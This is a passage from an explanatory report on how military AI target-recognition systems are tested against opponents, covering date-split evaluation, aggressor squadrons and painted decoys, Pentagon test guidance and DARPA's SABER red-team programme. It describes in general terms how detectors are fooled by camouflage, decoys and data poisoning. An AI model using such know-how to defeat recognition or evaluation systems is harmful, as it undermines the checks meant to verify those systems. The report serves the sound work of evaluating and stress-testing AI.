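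When a test splits data by date, the gap between the training and test data has to be long enough for something to change. Biggio and colleagues also split their emails by date, but testing on the later emails didn't reveal the differences between their eight filters. The same procedure exposed severe decay in the malware studies, which covered years.

A major advantage of testing on later data is that nobody has to guess what the opponent will do. But the data reflect what opponents did in the past, when they may not have known about recognition software or had much reason to evade it. A model that would have stayed accurate over the last five years could fail within weeks once drones start hitting the trucks it recognises.

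The later images also tend to be too easy, because a launcher can enter the test set only if somebody found and labelled it. Suppose an opponent had 200 launchers in the fifth year, analysts found 120 of them, and the detector recognises 90 of those, for a measured recall of 75%. If it would also miss the 80 launchers that nobody found, its true recall is 45%. The better an opponent hides its equipment, the more this kind of test overstates the detector's recall.

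### Exercises with a live opposing team

Air forces have long trained against people who play the enemy. According to Tanenbaum's *Aggressor's paint scheme gets a makeover*, the US Air Force's 64th Aggressor Squadron has done this since 1972 and paints its F-16 fighters to look like real threats. Its pilots also choose how to fight. OKdiario's *Así es el F-16 disfrazado de Su-34 que EEUU usa para entrenar* reports that in recent exercises the opposing side has designed problems in its own favour, as a real enemy would.

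The same article describes an F-16 that the training company Top Aces has painted like a Russian Su-34 strike aircraft. The company doesn't claim that the aircraft copies the Su-34's size or radar echo, and the real Su-34 is larger and has two engines. Testing recognition software on the painted F-16 could reveal a classifier that relies on paint, because it would classify the aircraft as a Su-34. The test couldn't show whether the software would recognise a real Su-34.

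American forces are working on closer imitations of enemy aircraft. OKdiario's *Los F-16 "agresores" de la Armada de EE. UU. adoptan el recubrimiento* reports that the US Navy is giving its opposing-team F-16s a coating that makes them harder to detect by radar. *US Air Force looks to acquire target drones* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants target drones that can mimic aircraft from stealth fighters to small drones. *US Air Force debuts 'Reaper' camo to mimic enemy forces* (Fletcher, 2026) describes a disruptive paint scheme that the Air Force introduced in December to make fighter pilots think harder in training. These efforts mainly train pilots, but developers could test recognition software in the same way.

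In such a test, crews with real trucks would get a budget and a few weeks to avoid detection, while the developers left their software unchanged. The referees would know where every truck was, so they could count misses directly, which is almost impossible in real operations. The crews might also come up with a trick that wasn't on the developers' list.

The main drawback is the small number of vehicles. If 20 trucks take part and the software finds ten, the margin of error is about

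2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 22 percentage points

either way, and filming the same trucks for longer hardly narrows it.

A red team plays the attacker to find a system's weaknesses. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025) argue that red teams for AI should borrow from cybersecurity, where teams imitate realistic opponents under formal rules of engagement. They add that AI systems often contain flaws that no patch can remove. A perfect decoy exposes such a flaw.

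### What American test guidance asks for

*Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) explains that Pentagon instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks go into more detail. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024, so it applied throughout 2025 and 2026 unless the department has replaced it. It assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational tests, which examine whether AI-enabled and autonomous systems work in realistic use, and live-fire tests, which examine how they stand up to weapons.

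The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, covers testing during development. The department's September guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) lists adversarial testing, continuous testing and runtime assurance (checks that run while the system is working) among its methods. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's test office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) likewise want testing to change from a single event to a process that starts early in a system's life.

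In March 2026 the Pentagon released a manual on cyber testing, which Jamison (2026) describes in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*. Executive Gov reports that the manual formalises adversarial testing and requires cyber validation before operational reviews. These measures should make it harder to steal a model or tamper with its data, but they don't deal with an opponent who repaints a truck, since that requires no access to a computer.

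The guidance takes a sensible approach, but naming adversarial testing as a method doesn't determine how skilled the opposing team must be or how much accuracy a system may lose. The Pentagon's test office also concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the tools are still emerging.

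### DARPA's red team for fielded systems

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme to build a red team for military AI. DARPA's *SABER* says that the ability to test deployed systems against an opponent is limited, and that the systems' security risks in operations "remain largely unknown". Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) warns that these results may not carry over to real operations.

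SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a 24-month plan that starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months with four exercises on unmanned ground vehicles, a similar stage with drones, and a final stage to write up the lessons. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told the outlet that testers have focused too much on the model. An opponent can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. The Red Flag unit that flew without its new file supports Bastian's point, because a test of the file alone would have found nothing wrong.

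DARPA was still awarding contracts in 2026. In February, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The programme has publicly reported the gap it is meant to fill, but no exercise results appear to be public as of December 2026. The exercises involve ground vehicles and drones, so their results may have little relevance to software that searches satellite images.

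### Do such tests predict survival in use?

These tests can show that a design is weak. If a few soldiers with $200 of paint defeat a detector in a week, an army at war will probably defeat it too. The tests can also help developers choose between designs, as in the spam experiment.

A pass is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how good the opposing team was. Suppose half of all designs have a cheap weakness, and a skilled team finds that weakness in 80% of them. If a design survives the test, the chance that it has a cheap weakness anyway is

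(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

If the team finds only 30% of such weaknesses, the figure is 41%. Nobody knows what share a real team finds, and an opponent has years to search, while the team had weeks.

None of the tests gives a date by which a system will fail. To find out whether they at least rank designs correctly, someone would have to field several designs, record how long each one lasted and compare that with the test results. A useless test would rank three designs correctly by chance one time in six, and five designs one time in 120. But armed forces seldom field five rival detectors against the same opponent, and they have good reason to keep the results secret.
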